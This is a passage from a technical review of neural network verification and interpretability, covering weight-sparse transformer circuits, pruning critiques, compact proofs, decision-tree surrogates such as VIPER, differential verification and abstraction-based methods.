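The size of an explanation also depends heavily on training settings. When Bassan and colleagues varied only the attack's step size on CIFAR-10, the average explanation ranged from 7% to 20% of the image, while the share of explanations that withstood the attack stayed between 89% and 91%. When they reduced the weight on L_card almost to zero on MNIST, the size settled at 50%. They attribute this to the random initial weights, which put about half the features above the threshold. That arbitrary half was probably enough to determine the network's decision,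 so changing it would barely have reduced the loss.

The explanations from probabilistic masking on text are also close to 50%, so they may be partly arbitrary. The published examples are more encouraging because they include telling phrases, such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv" from a negative review.

The network could also learn to encode the class in the positions of the pixels it selects. The part that selects the features receives the whole input and trains together with the part that classifies the masked version, so the two could learn to keep one group of pixels for every 3 and another for every 8. The explanation would be small and would pass the check, but it would not show what made the image look like a 3.

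The experiments do not show whether this happens. On the sentence pairs, explanations trained with the mask token kept the decision in 96% of cases when that token replaced the other words, but in only 45% when random words replaced them. A code could cause such a drop, but so could random words that change the meaning of the sentences. Bassan and colleagues always test an explanation on the network that produced it. Testing it on a separately trained network would help distinguish these two causes, because that network would not have learned the code.

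## Language models trained with few connections

An explanation can also consist of part of the network instead of part of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the term "circuit" for a set of components and connections that together account for one behaviour. Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to read because each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually takes part in many unrelated behaviours. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025; ICML 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by holding almost all weights at zero during training. Others had done this to help solvers, but Gao and colleagues wanted to make the network readable for people.

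### Holding weights at zero

The networks are small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each place in the list is a channel. MLP layers and attention layers read from these channels and add their results back. An MLP layer consists of neurons that process each token separately. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. For each token, the head then adds up the values of earlier tokens, weighted by how well their keys match that token's query.

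Most of the models had 8 layers and 2,048 channels and were trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction of weights it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. One component, a table of how often each token follows another, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies.

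### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

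For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that still performs well:

1. It gives every node a trainable number and keeps the node only if that number is positive.
2. It freezes each removed node at its average value over the training data, which is known as mean ablation.
3. It adjusts the numbers to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The on/off step needs a substitute gradient, as in binary networks.
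4. It picks the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss the correct token gets a probability of about 86% on (geometric) average.

The pruning ensures that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that the task loss stays low when everything outside the circuit is frozen. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only its nodes. Task performance fell sharply.

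### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in an early MLP layer help the model choose the closing quotation mark. The first is positive on both single and double opening marks, so it detects quotes. The second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so it records the type. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The final token has a constant positive query, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then favours a double closing mark if the copied value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

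Treating the query as constant is a simplification. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training data, the loss rose by about a sixth as much as when they removed the head's output. They called this increase small, but it suggests that the query varies in some other contexts. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network, so most of what these parts do is unrelated to this task.

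A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold. If this description is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors in the full model, and the first also did so in dense models of similar ability. The success of these predictions is stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size. However, the circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

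### Smaller circuits at a high price

Sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal loss on the training data. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits further but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because it has more ways to arrange its connections and fewer of them per neuron. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

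Sparsity probably has to be imposed during training to make circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that vision transformers pruned after training had larger circuits than the dense originals. The comparison with language models trained to be sparse is imperfect, since the pruned models processed images and most kept a far larger share of their weights.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors multiply matrices in solid blocks, and scattered nonzero weights leave those blocks almost empty. On Nvidia's H100, the units that work on blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Many neurons also stop contributing during training. Gao and colleagues expect progress on both problems, but they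 argue that even purpose-built chips would not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight individually takes up space on the chip.

The researchers conclude that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and that training an interpretable frontier model from scratch this way is infeasible. They propose instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for patterns from these models in larger ones.

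### Bridges to an existing model

Another proposal is to tie a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model together with a bridge before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences in output when a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other. With L layers there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the two models, so training covers only mixtures with a single crossing.

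In the test, the researchers changed one node of the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model. On a prompt with a double quotation mark, they moved the channel for the type of quotation mark towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second channel, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The test used two hand-picked channels in four-layer models, so it shows that some features carry over but not that the two models compute in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, where explaining the whole frontier model would take too many resources.

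### Do the circuits show what the model computes?

A February 2026 replication of the main experiments used models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked readable, though on one of three tasks the advantage was slight and some sparse models lacked it. But further tests indicated that pruning can produce circuits that the full model does not use.

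One test used pruning to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, which is somewhat reassuring, but pruning had still created a behaviour through the choice of what to remove.

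Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him" because it refers to the first person. Every prompt used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. On pairs of the same gender, where that shortcut always fails, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits relied on the shortcut, although the full model must have relied on something else.

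Individual parts also played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it spread its attention evenly, which worked only because the remaining value channels responded to nothing but names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. The necessity test cannot detect such changes because it checks whether the model needs a node, not what the node does.

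The replication froze removed nodes at zero instead of at their average value, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The results are therefore evidence against the pruning method, but less direct evidence against the version Gao and colleagues used. They do not show whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

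Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this, namely that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, under which a supposedly irrelevant node may take any value that it takes on the training data. They defended using averages by arguing that unusual combinations of values should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for nodes removed at random, but pruning searches for removals that lower the task loss. One response to the replication argued that the effects of many removed nodes can cancel out, and proposed removing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead.

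### Explaining single weights

Pruning always starts from a chosen task, but a weight may do something different outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tried to explain single weights over the whole range of training text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

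To score a rule f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f holds. If L₀ is the loss of the full model, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where f holds, then

recovery(f) = (L₁ − L_f) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the rule covers all the places where the weight matters. A rule that always holds would achieve this trivially, so a rule may hold for at most half of all tokens, and restoring the weight only where the rule fails must recover at most 25% of the effect. A weight passes if restoring it only where the rule holds also recovers at least 75%. For the rule about *import* and *from*, restoring the weight recovered 100% of the effect where the rule held and 0% where it failed.

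The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on text not used to write the rules. In the last column, a weight counted as passing only if its average score over ten separate samples passed reliably.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

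The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These match the results of the easier test. The stricter test gives lower rates for every model but a larger relative gap between sparse and dense models. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but not the order of the four models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rate.

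Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also state that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this is mainly because about 98% or 99% of them are zero. Most of the nonzero weights lack a reliable rule, perhaps because the rules can describe only nearby tokens and not, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

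### Finding a circuit and proving it

Sparse training thus makes one explanation query easier in practice: finding a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size, not the time a verifier needs, so their results don't show that verification queries also become easier.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding circuits is computationally hard in general. A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible subsets, and checking one subset over a continuous range of inputs is itself a verification query. A greedy search avoids trying every subset, but it is less reliable for circuits than for input features. Suppose a network has three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and returns 1 if an odd number of those outputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so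 the result is always x₂. Removing any one component can change the result, so a search that removes one at a time would keep all three, even though both copies of x₁ could be removed together.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives conditions under which enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One condition is that the circuit must agree with the network for every value the removed components could take over a region of inputs, not only for one frozen value. When all the conditions hold, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, as it does for input features. A weaker guarantee takes far fewer checks. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful, and a binary search finds such a circuit with a number of checks that grows only logarithmically with the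 network's size.

Hadad and colleagues check a circuit by placing a copy of it beside the full network, feeding both the same input, and using α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, a search using these proofs took 2,971 seconds per circuit and kept 19 filters on average. A search that checked only sample inputs took 0.23 seconds and kept 16, but just 46.5% of its circuits stayed faithful when the inputs could vary slightly.

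They also tested circuits found by freezing the removed parts at their average values, as was done for the sparse transformers. When those parts could take other values that occur nearby, between 33% and 63% of the circuits stayed faithful, depending on the data set. These were small image networks, so the rates may not carry over to language models, but the results still support the warning in the replication that a circuit can depend on the values at which the removed parts are frozen.

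### Proofs that follow the mechanism

Understanding a mechanism can also shorten a proof about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some value. The proofs of interest lie between running the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof, and claiming only that the accuracy is at least zero, which needs no work but is useless.

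Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 10, 12, 9, 3, the number 12 gets about 90% of the attention.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
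|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the attention pattern too | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on simplified sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the sequences that mix these simplified ones. The third proof groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst about them. Its guarantee is much lower because it takes the worst case for several parts of the model separately, even when these worst cases cannot occur together. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. Without a correction that keeps shared variation together,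 the third proof's guarantee is only 34.9%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a good one should give a tight bound from a short proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the idea to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into a single reordering. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither explanation gave a useful bound. Their new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking it was three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. The checking program builds an idealised network from the explanation and bounds how far the real network can deviate from it, so the guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be weaker.

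Those deviations are the main obstacle to proofs about longer computations. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such errors often don't add up in practice for reasons that have no short explanation. Weight-sparse training might help, because a weight of exactly zero leaves no error to bound, but neither set of proofs covers a weight-sparse model. Both tasks also have a correct answer for every input. To prove something similar about a model that writes Python, researchers would first have to define the correct next token.

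## Verifying a simpler model in place of the network

When a trained network is too hard to verify, a developer can build a simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate, and verify the surrogate instead. The proof covers the system in use if the surrogate replaces the network, but if the network stays in use, the proof applies to it only if someone also bounds the difference between the two models. Developers can also keep the network and verify an abstraction, a smaller network constructed so that any property proved for it also holds for the original.

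### Replacing a policy with a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, replaced neural network control policies with decision trees. They trained a network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then used it to train a tree. The tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which specifies an action.

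Copying the network's behaviour on its own runs is not enough. A tree that makes a small mistake can drift into situations that the network never got into, and it has no examples of what to do there. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy (the network in the first round, the latest tree afterwards) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
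3. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing each state s with a probability proportional to a weight w(s).
4. Train a new tree on that set with a standard algorithm.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the future reward for taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and V(s) is the future reward for following the network straight away. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Suppose a policy has to balance a pole. If a wrong push costs 2 points of reward when the pole is upright and 200 when it is about to fall, VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often. The tree then spends its nodes where mistakes are expensive. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER, the method it builds on, treats all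 states alike and needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a related algorithm can lose compared with the network. The proof doesn't cover VIPER's trees, because it requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. The limit also concerns average reward, and a policy with a high average can still fail badly in rare states, so any safety guarantee has to come from verifying the finished tree.

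| Task | Nodes in tree | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Property checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses | under 5 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | robustness at five states | under 3 s each |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | none | – |

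Toy Pong and the decision tree that plays it are both piecewise linear, so Bastani and colleagues could write 40 steps of play as one formula and use an SMT solver to search for a starting position that loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within those 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the proof covers unlimited play.

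The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test at the top, and found that lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. The original network did not make this mistake, so the fault was new to the tree, even though the tree earned a perfect average reward. The researchers could prove that the repaired tree had no remaining faults, but they had no way of knowing whether the network had others.

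The other proofs are more limited. The pole-balancing proof uses a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they checked only how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action. This is easy for a tree because each leaf covers a box-shaped set of states, and the verifier only has to find the nearest leaf with another action. The tree also reads positions and speeds instead of pixels, so the result does not cover errors in extracting those numbers from the screen.

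For comparison, they ran Reluplex on a network at the same five Pong states. It took 12 to 649 seconds on four of them and gave no answer on the fifth within an hour. The gap is probably smaller now. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists α,β-CROWN, which is much newer than Reluplex, among the tools that verify trained policies directly.

### Smaller trees, automata and programs

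Later work has extended VIPER and tried to shrink its trees. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts the method to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify an extracted policy one edit at a time. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the policy's reward is not meaningfully worse. The test relies on sample runs, so a safety proof for the original tree would not automatically hold for the simplified one.

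A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, is a natural surrogate for a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) build the automaton with L*, a classic learning algorithm that uses two kinds of query. The first is whether a given sequence belongs to the target class, which can be answered by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct for all sequences, which is much harder to answer. Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton with a finite approximation of the network's internal states, so a match is good evidence of equivalence but not a proof.

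Policies can also be short programs. Bastani and colleagues report that an early method of this kind performed worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole.

### Why agreement on samples is not enough

If the network stays in use, the surrogate's behaviour matters only as evidence about the network. The usual measure of how closely the two match is fidelity, the share of sampled inputs on which they make the same decision.

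Suppose the network and the simpler model agree on all of 10,000 independent random inputs. If their true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. We can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on at most about 0.03% of inputs. At that rate, a controller that makes ten decisions per second could still disagree with the simpler model about 11 times an hour. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and an attacker would choose inputs from outside it.

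Even on that distribution, samples can't bound the surrogate's error on the worst input. Three ReLUs are enough to add a narrow spike to a network's score. If the spike covers a millionth of the input range, 10,000 uniformly random samples have about a 1% chance of hitting it, however high the spike is. The network's score could then reach 1,000 even though the surrogate's score provably stays below 1.

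Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, illustrate how much depends on testing when a simpler model is verified in place of the network. They trained networks to steer groups of five to seven drones that exchange messages, and extracted a decision tree for each drone. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out cases. An episode can last 200 steps, so at that rate each drone's tree would disagree with its network about four times in a full-length episode.

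Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in random processes. The model met 16 of their 18 requirements, including all five safety thresholds. For seven drones, the model's probability of a collision was at most 0.41%, below the 1% threshold. They also simulated the original networks and observed a collision rate of 0.38%.

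The two figures are close, but the PRISM result is not a guaranteed upper limit for the networks. The model considers drones in pairs and represents the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that provably conservative bounds would require different methods. They also estimate that errors in these statistics could add as much as 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. They claim that the total would still be well below 1%, but 0.41% plus 1.68 points is 2.09%.

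The evidence about the networks comes from the simulations, which estimate the collision rate without using a tree. The tree can still help engineers find suspicious behaviour to test in the network. The bridges between sparse and dense language models have the same limitation, because training makes the two models similar but doesn't bound the difference between them.

### How much difference a proof can tolerate

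The condition for pruned copies applies to any surrogate that outputs scores. If, everywhere in the region, each class score differs by at most d between the surrogate and the network, and the surrogate's proved margin exceeds 2d, the network gives the same label as the surrogate. With d = 0.3, a margin of 0.7 is enough, but 0.5 is not, because scores of 1.0 and 0.5 in the surrogate could be 0.7 and 0.8 in the network.

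This condition suits surrogates that are themselves neural networks, such as pruned or quantised copies. It does not help with trees like VIPER's, which output an action but no scores. A tree could store a score at each leaf, but those scores would jump at every threshold, while a ReLU network's scores change continuously. If a tree's score jumps by 1, the network's score must differ from the tree's by at least 0.5 on one side of the threshold, so d cannot be small there.

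### Bounding the difference between two networks

Bounding the outputs of both networks separately and subtracting is a poor way to find d, even when the networks are identical. If each output lies between 0 and 1, subtraction allows a difference of up to 1, although the true difference is zero.

Differential verification avoids this problem by tracking the difference itself. *ReluDiff* (2020) pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other and moves through both networks in lock-step. If z′ and z″ are the values entering a layer, and W′ and W″ are the two weight matrices, then

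W′z′ − W″z″ = W′(z′ − z″) + (W′ − W″)z″

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Any difference in the biases is also added. Applying a ReLU to both values never increases the gap between them. Suppose a neuron computes 0.5z and its rounded copy computes 0.6z, with z between 0 and 1. Bounding the two outputs separately allows a difference between −0.6 and 0.5, but the formula gives −0.1z, which lies between −0.1 and 0.

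*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds and ran up to 1,000 times faster than the previous best tool. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced a tool called VeryDiff in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. It computes a zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, and splits the input region in half when the bounds are too loose. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, which had to treat the two networks as one larger network. The speed-up is the median over queries that both tools solved.

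| Networks and property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, outputs nearly equal | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| MNIST, outputs nearly equal | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle physics, same label at high confidence | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The MNIST speed-up may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on MNIST (110 compared with 62).

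These networks are small. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and the particle classifiers are intended for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where they have to meet strict real-time limits. The method also requires both networks to have the same number of layers, and the speed-ups may shrink as the difference between their weights grows. Teuber and colleagues tested pruned networks and can handle missing neurons by filling the gaps with zeros, so *SimCert* (2026) overstates the limitations of existing differential tools when it claims that they don't support pruned networks at all.

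Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee equal labels, because a small change can reverse two close scores. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two ReLU networks always give the same label is coNP-complete, and tracking the difference did not speed up this check in their experiments. It did help when they required agreement only where one network was confident. Confidence here means the probability that a classifier calculates from its scores with the softmax function. If the confidence in a class is at least δ, its score leads every other score by at least

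ln(δ / (1 − δ))

which is about 2.2 for a confidence of 90%. By the margin condition above, the other network must then give the same label if d is below 1.1. VeryDiff itself solves a linear program that uses more information than d alone. Some of the resulting guarantees are still very weak. For three of the particle classifiers, it could guarantee agreement only where the confidence was at least 99.99999%.

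Another way to save work is to reuse parts of a proof for the original network when verifying the compressed one. *MUC-G4* (2025) finds that this works better for quantised networks than for pruned ones, whose neurons may behave less like those in the original network.

### Merging neurons so that proofs carry over

An abstraction does not have to match the network closely. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) consider a network with a single output y and the specification that y never exceeds a constant c. (Many other specifications reduce to this form if one adds a few neurons.) They construct a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network stays below c, so does the original. The method works as follows:

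1. Split each hidden neuron into up to four copies without changing what the network computes. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value either always pushes the final output up or always pushes it down.
2. Merge copies of the same kind within a layer. If raising them pushes the output up, give the merged neuron the largest of their incoming weights from each source. If it pushes the output down, use the smallest. In both cases, add up the outgoing weights.
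3. Verify the merged network. If the specification holds, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the original network. If it violates the specification there too, it is real. If not, split a merged neuron and return to step 3.

For example, a network that computes max(0, 2x) + max(0, 3x) for x between 0 and 1 never outputs more than 5. Merging its two neurons gives 2·max(0, 3x), which never exceeds 6. The merged network is enough to prove that the original network's output stays below 7. For a limit of 5.5, the verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample, but the original network outputs only 5 there, so the neurons have to be split again. This process always ends, because in the worst case it undoes every merge.

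*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a data set by keeping one of each pair and adding the other's outgoing weights to its own. This changes the network's behaviour very little on those examples, but it does not guarantee that the new output is always higher or always lower than the original's. Proving a property of the original network from the smaller one would therefore need a bound on the error.

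Elboher and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu networks using the verifier Marabou, with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the system's advice, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with abstraction. For the queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045, a factor of about 61. The abstract networks used to settle these queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the 310 in the originals, because the initial splitting can quadruple the number of hidden neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the abstract networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

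On 900 robustness queries, abstraction cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the abstract networks averaged 104 neurons. But it solved 805 queries, compared with 893 for Marabou run directly. Abstraction sped up easy queries but left some unsolved that Marabou could answer, so running both in parallel would be a sensible precaution.

### Explanations from a smaller model

An explanation proved for a surrogate applies directly only to the surrogate. For example, the tests on the path to a tree's leaf determine the tree's decision, but the network may depend on other features. Farooq and Iqbal's trees even use different inputs from the networks. Their tests use features from a set of 50 hand-designed ones, such as the distance to the nearest target, because trees that used the 14 raw observations matched the networks only 78.2% of the time.

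The margin condition applies to explanations too. If the surrogate's margin stays above 2d while the features in S are held fixed and the others vary, S is a sufficient explanation for the network as well. Even if S is minimal for the surrogate, it may not be minimal for the network, because a smaller set of features may be sufficient there.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons to avoid estimating d separately. Their abstract network includes the error from merging in its output, so it returns a range for each score that always contains the true value. In an example of this from *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), two neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the final score. The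 abstract network can add this range directly to the output.

A set of features is sufficient for the abstract network if the lowest possible score of the chosen class is above the highest possible score of every other class. It is then sufficient for the original network too. The search proceeds feature by feature, like the standard greedy search, but starts each check on a small network:

- If the abstract network proves that the remaining features are sufficient, the search drops the feature.
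- If it finds a counterexample that also changes the original network's decision, the search keeps the feature.
- If the counterexample does not change the original's decision, the search splits some merged neurons and tries again.

In the paper's toy example with three features, the search can prove only that the second and third features are sufficient together when it uses the heavily merged network. With the third feature alone, the two classes' ranges overlap, at 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. After the search splits off one neuron, the ranges become 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, so the third feature is sufficient on its own. If every check finishes, the search returns the same explanation that the greedy search would find on the full network.

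The table shows the average time for a complete search and the average number of features in the explanation when Bassan and colleagues stopped both searches early. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| Data | Time, full network | Time, with abstraction | Time limit | Size, full network | Size, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
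| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

The total time fell by 36% to 56%, far less than in the best results for single queries. Abstraction is more useful when time is short, because every intermediate explanation is already sufficient and the explanations get much smaller early on. The post-hoc methods Anchors and SIS gave sufficient explanations for at most 25% of the images.

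### Is a faithful surrogate as complex as the network?

One objection to surrogates is that any model faithful enough to trust must be about as complex as the network. Suppose a network decides whether x₁ is greater than x₂, with both between 0 and 1. A single neuron can compute the difference exactly. Each split in a decision tree compares only one input with a threshold, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. A tree that divides the square into 25 vertical strips, with one threshold in each, disagrees with the network on 1% of the square. Reducing this to 0.1% takes 250 strips.

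The objection is convincing when people are meant to understand the surrogate. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person cannot work through the calculations of a deep VIPER tree, even though each decision has an explicit rule.

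A large tree can still be easy to verify. For a query about one decision, the work grows with the number of leaves, whereas each unstable ReLU in a network can double the number of cases. The advantage is weaker when a query covers a long sequence of decisions. The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow up to 16⁴⁰ combinations of leaves, and the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

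A tree that replaces the network only has to perform the task well and pass verification. It doesn't have to match the network faithfully. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole. With a tree in control, the running robot lost about 4% of its reward. Some developers might accept that loss in return for a proof, although Bastani and colleagues did not attempt one for the robot.

The objection matters most when the network stays in use. Differential verification works best when the surrogate has the same layers as the network and nearly the same weights, but such a surrogate is not much simpler. Trees are simpler to verify, but the lock-step method cannot compare them with a network because they have no matching neurons. Abstraction partly avoids this problem because it needs only a one-sided bound for one specification. How far it can simplify the network depends on the query.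 For the same ACAS Xu networks, the abstractions averaged 104 neurons on one set of queries and 385 on another.

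## What these designs cost in accuracy and compute

Networks that are easier to verify usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than networks trained only for accuracy. Part of this loss comes from making the network robust. Adversarially trained networks lose accuracy for the same reason, even though verifiers can prove little about them. Another part comes from making the robustness provable. Published comparisons often combine the two into a single drop in accuracy. Many also leave out the computing time needed to train, tune, verify and run the network.

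### The same robustness training with and without a penalty for provability

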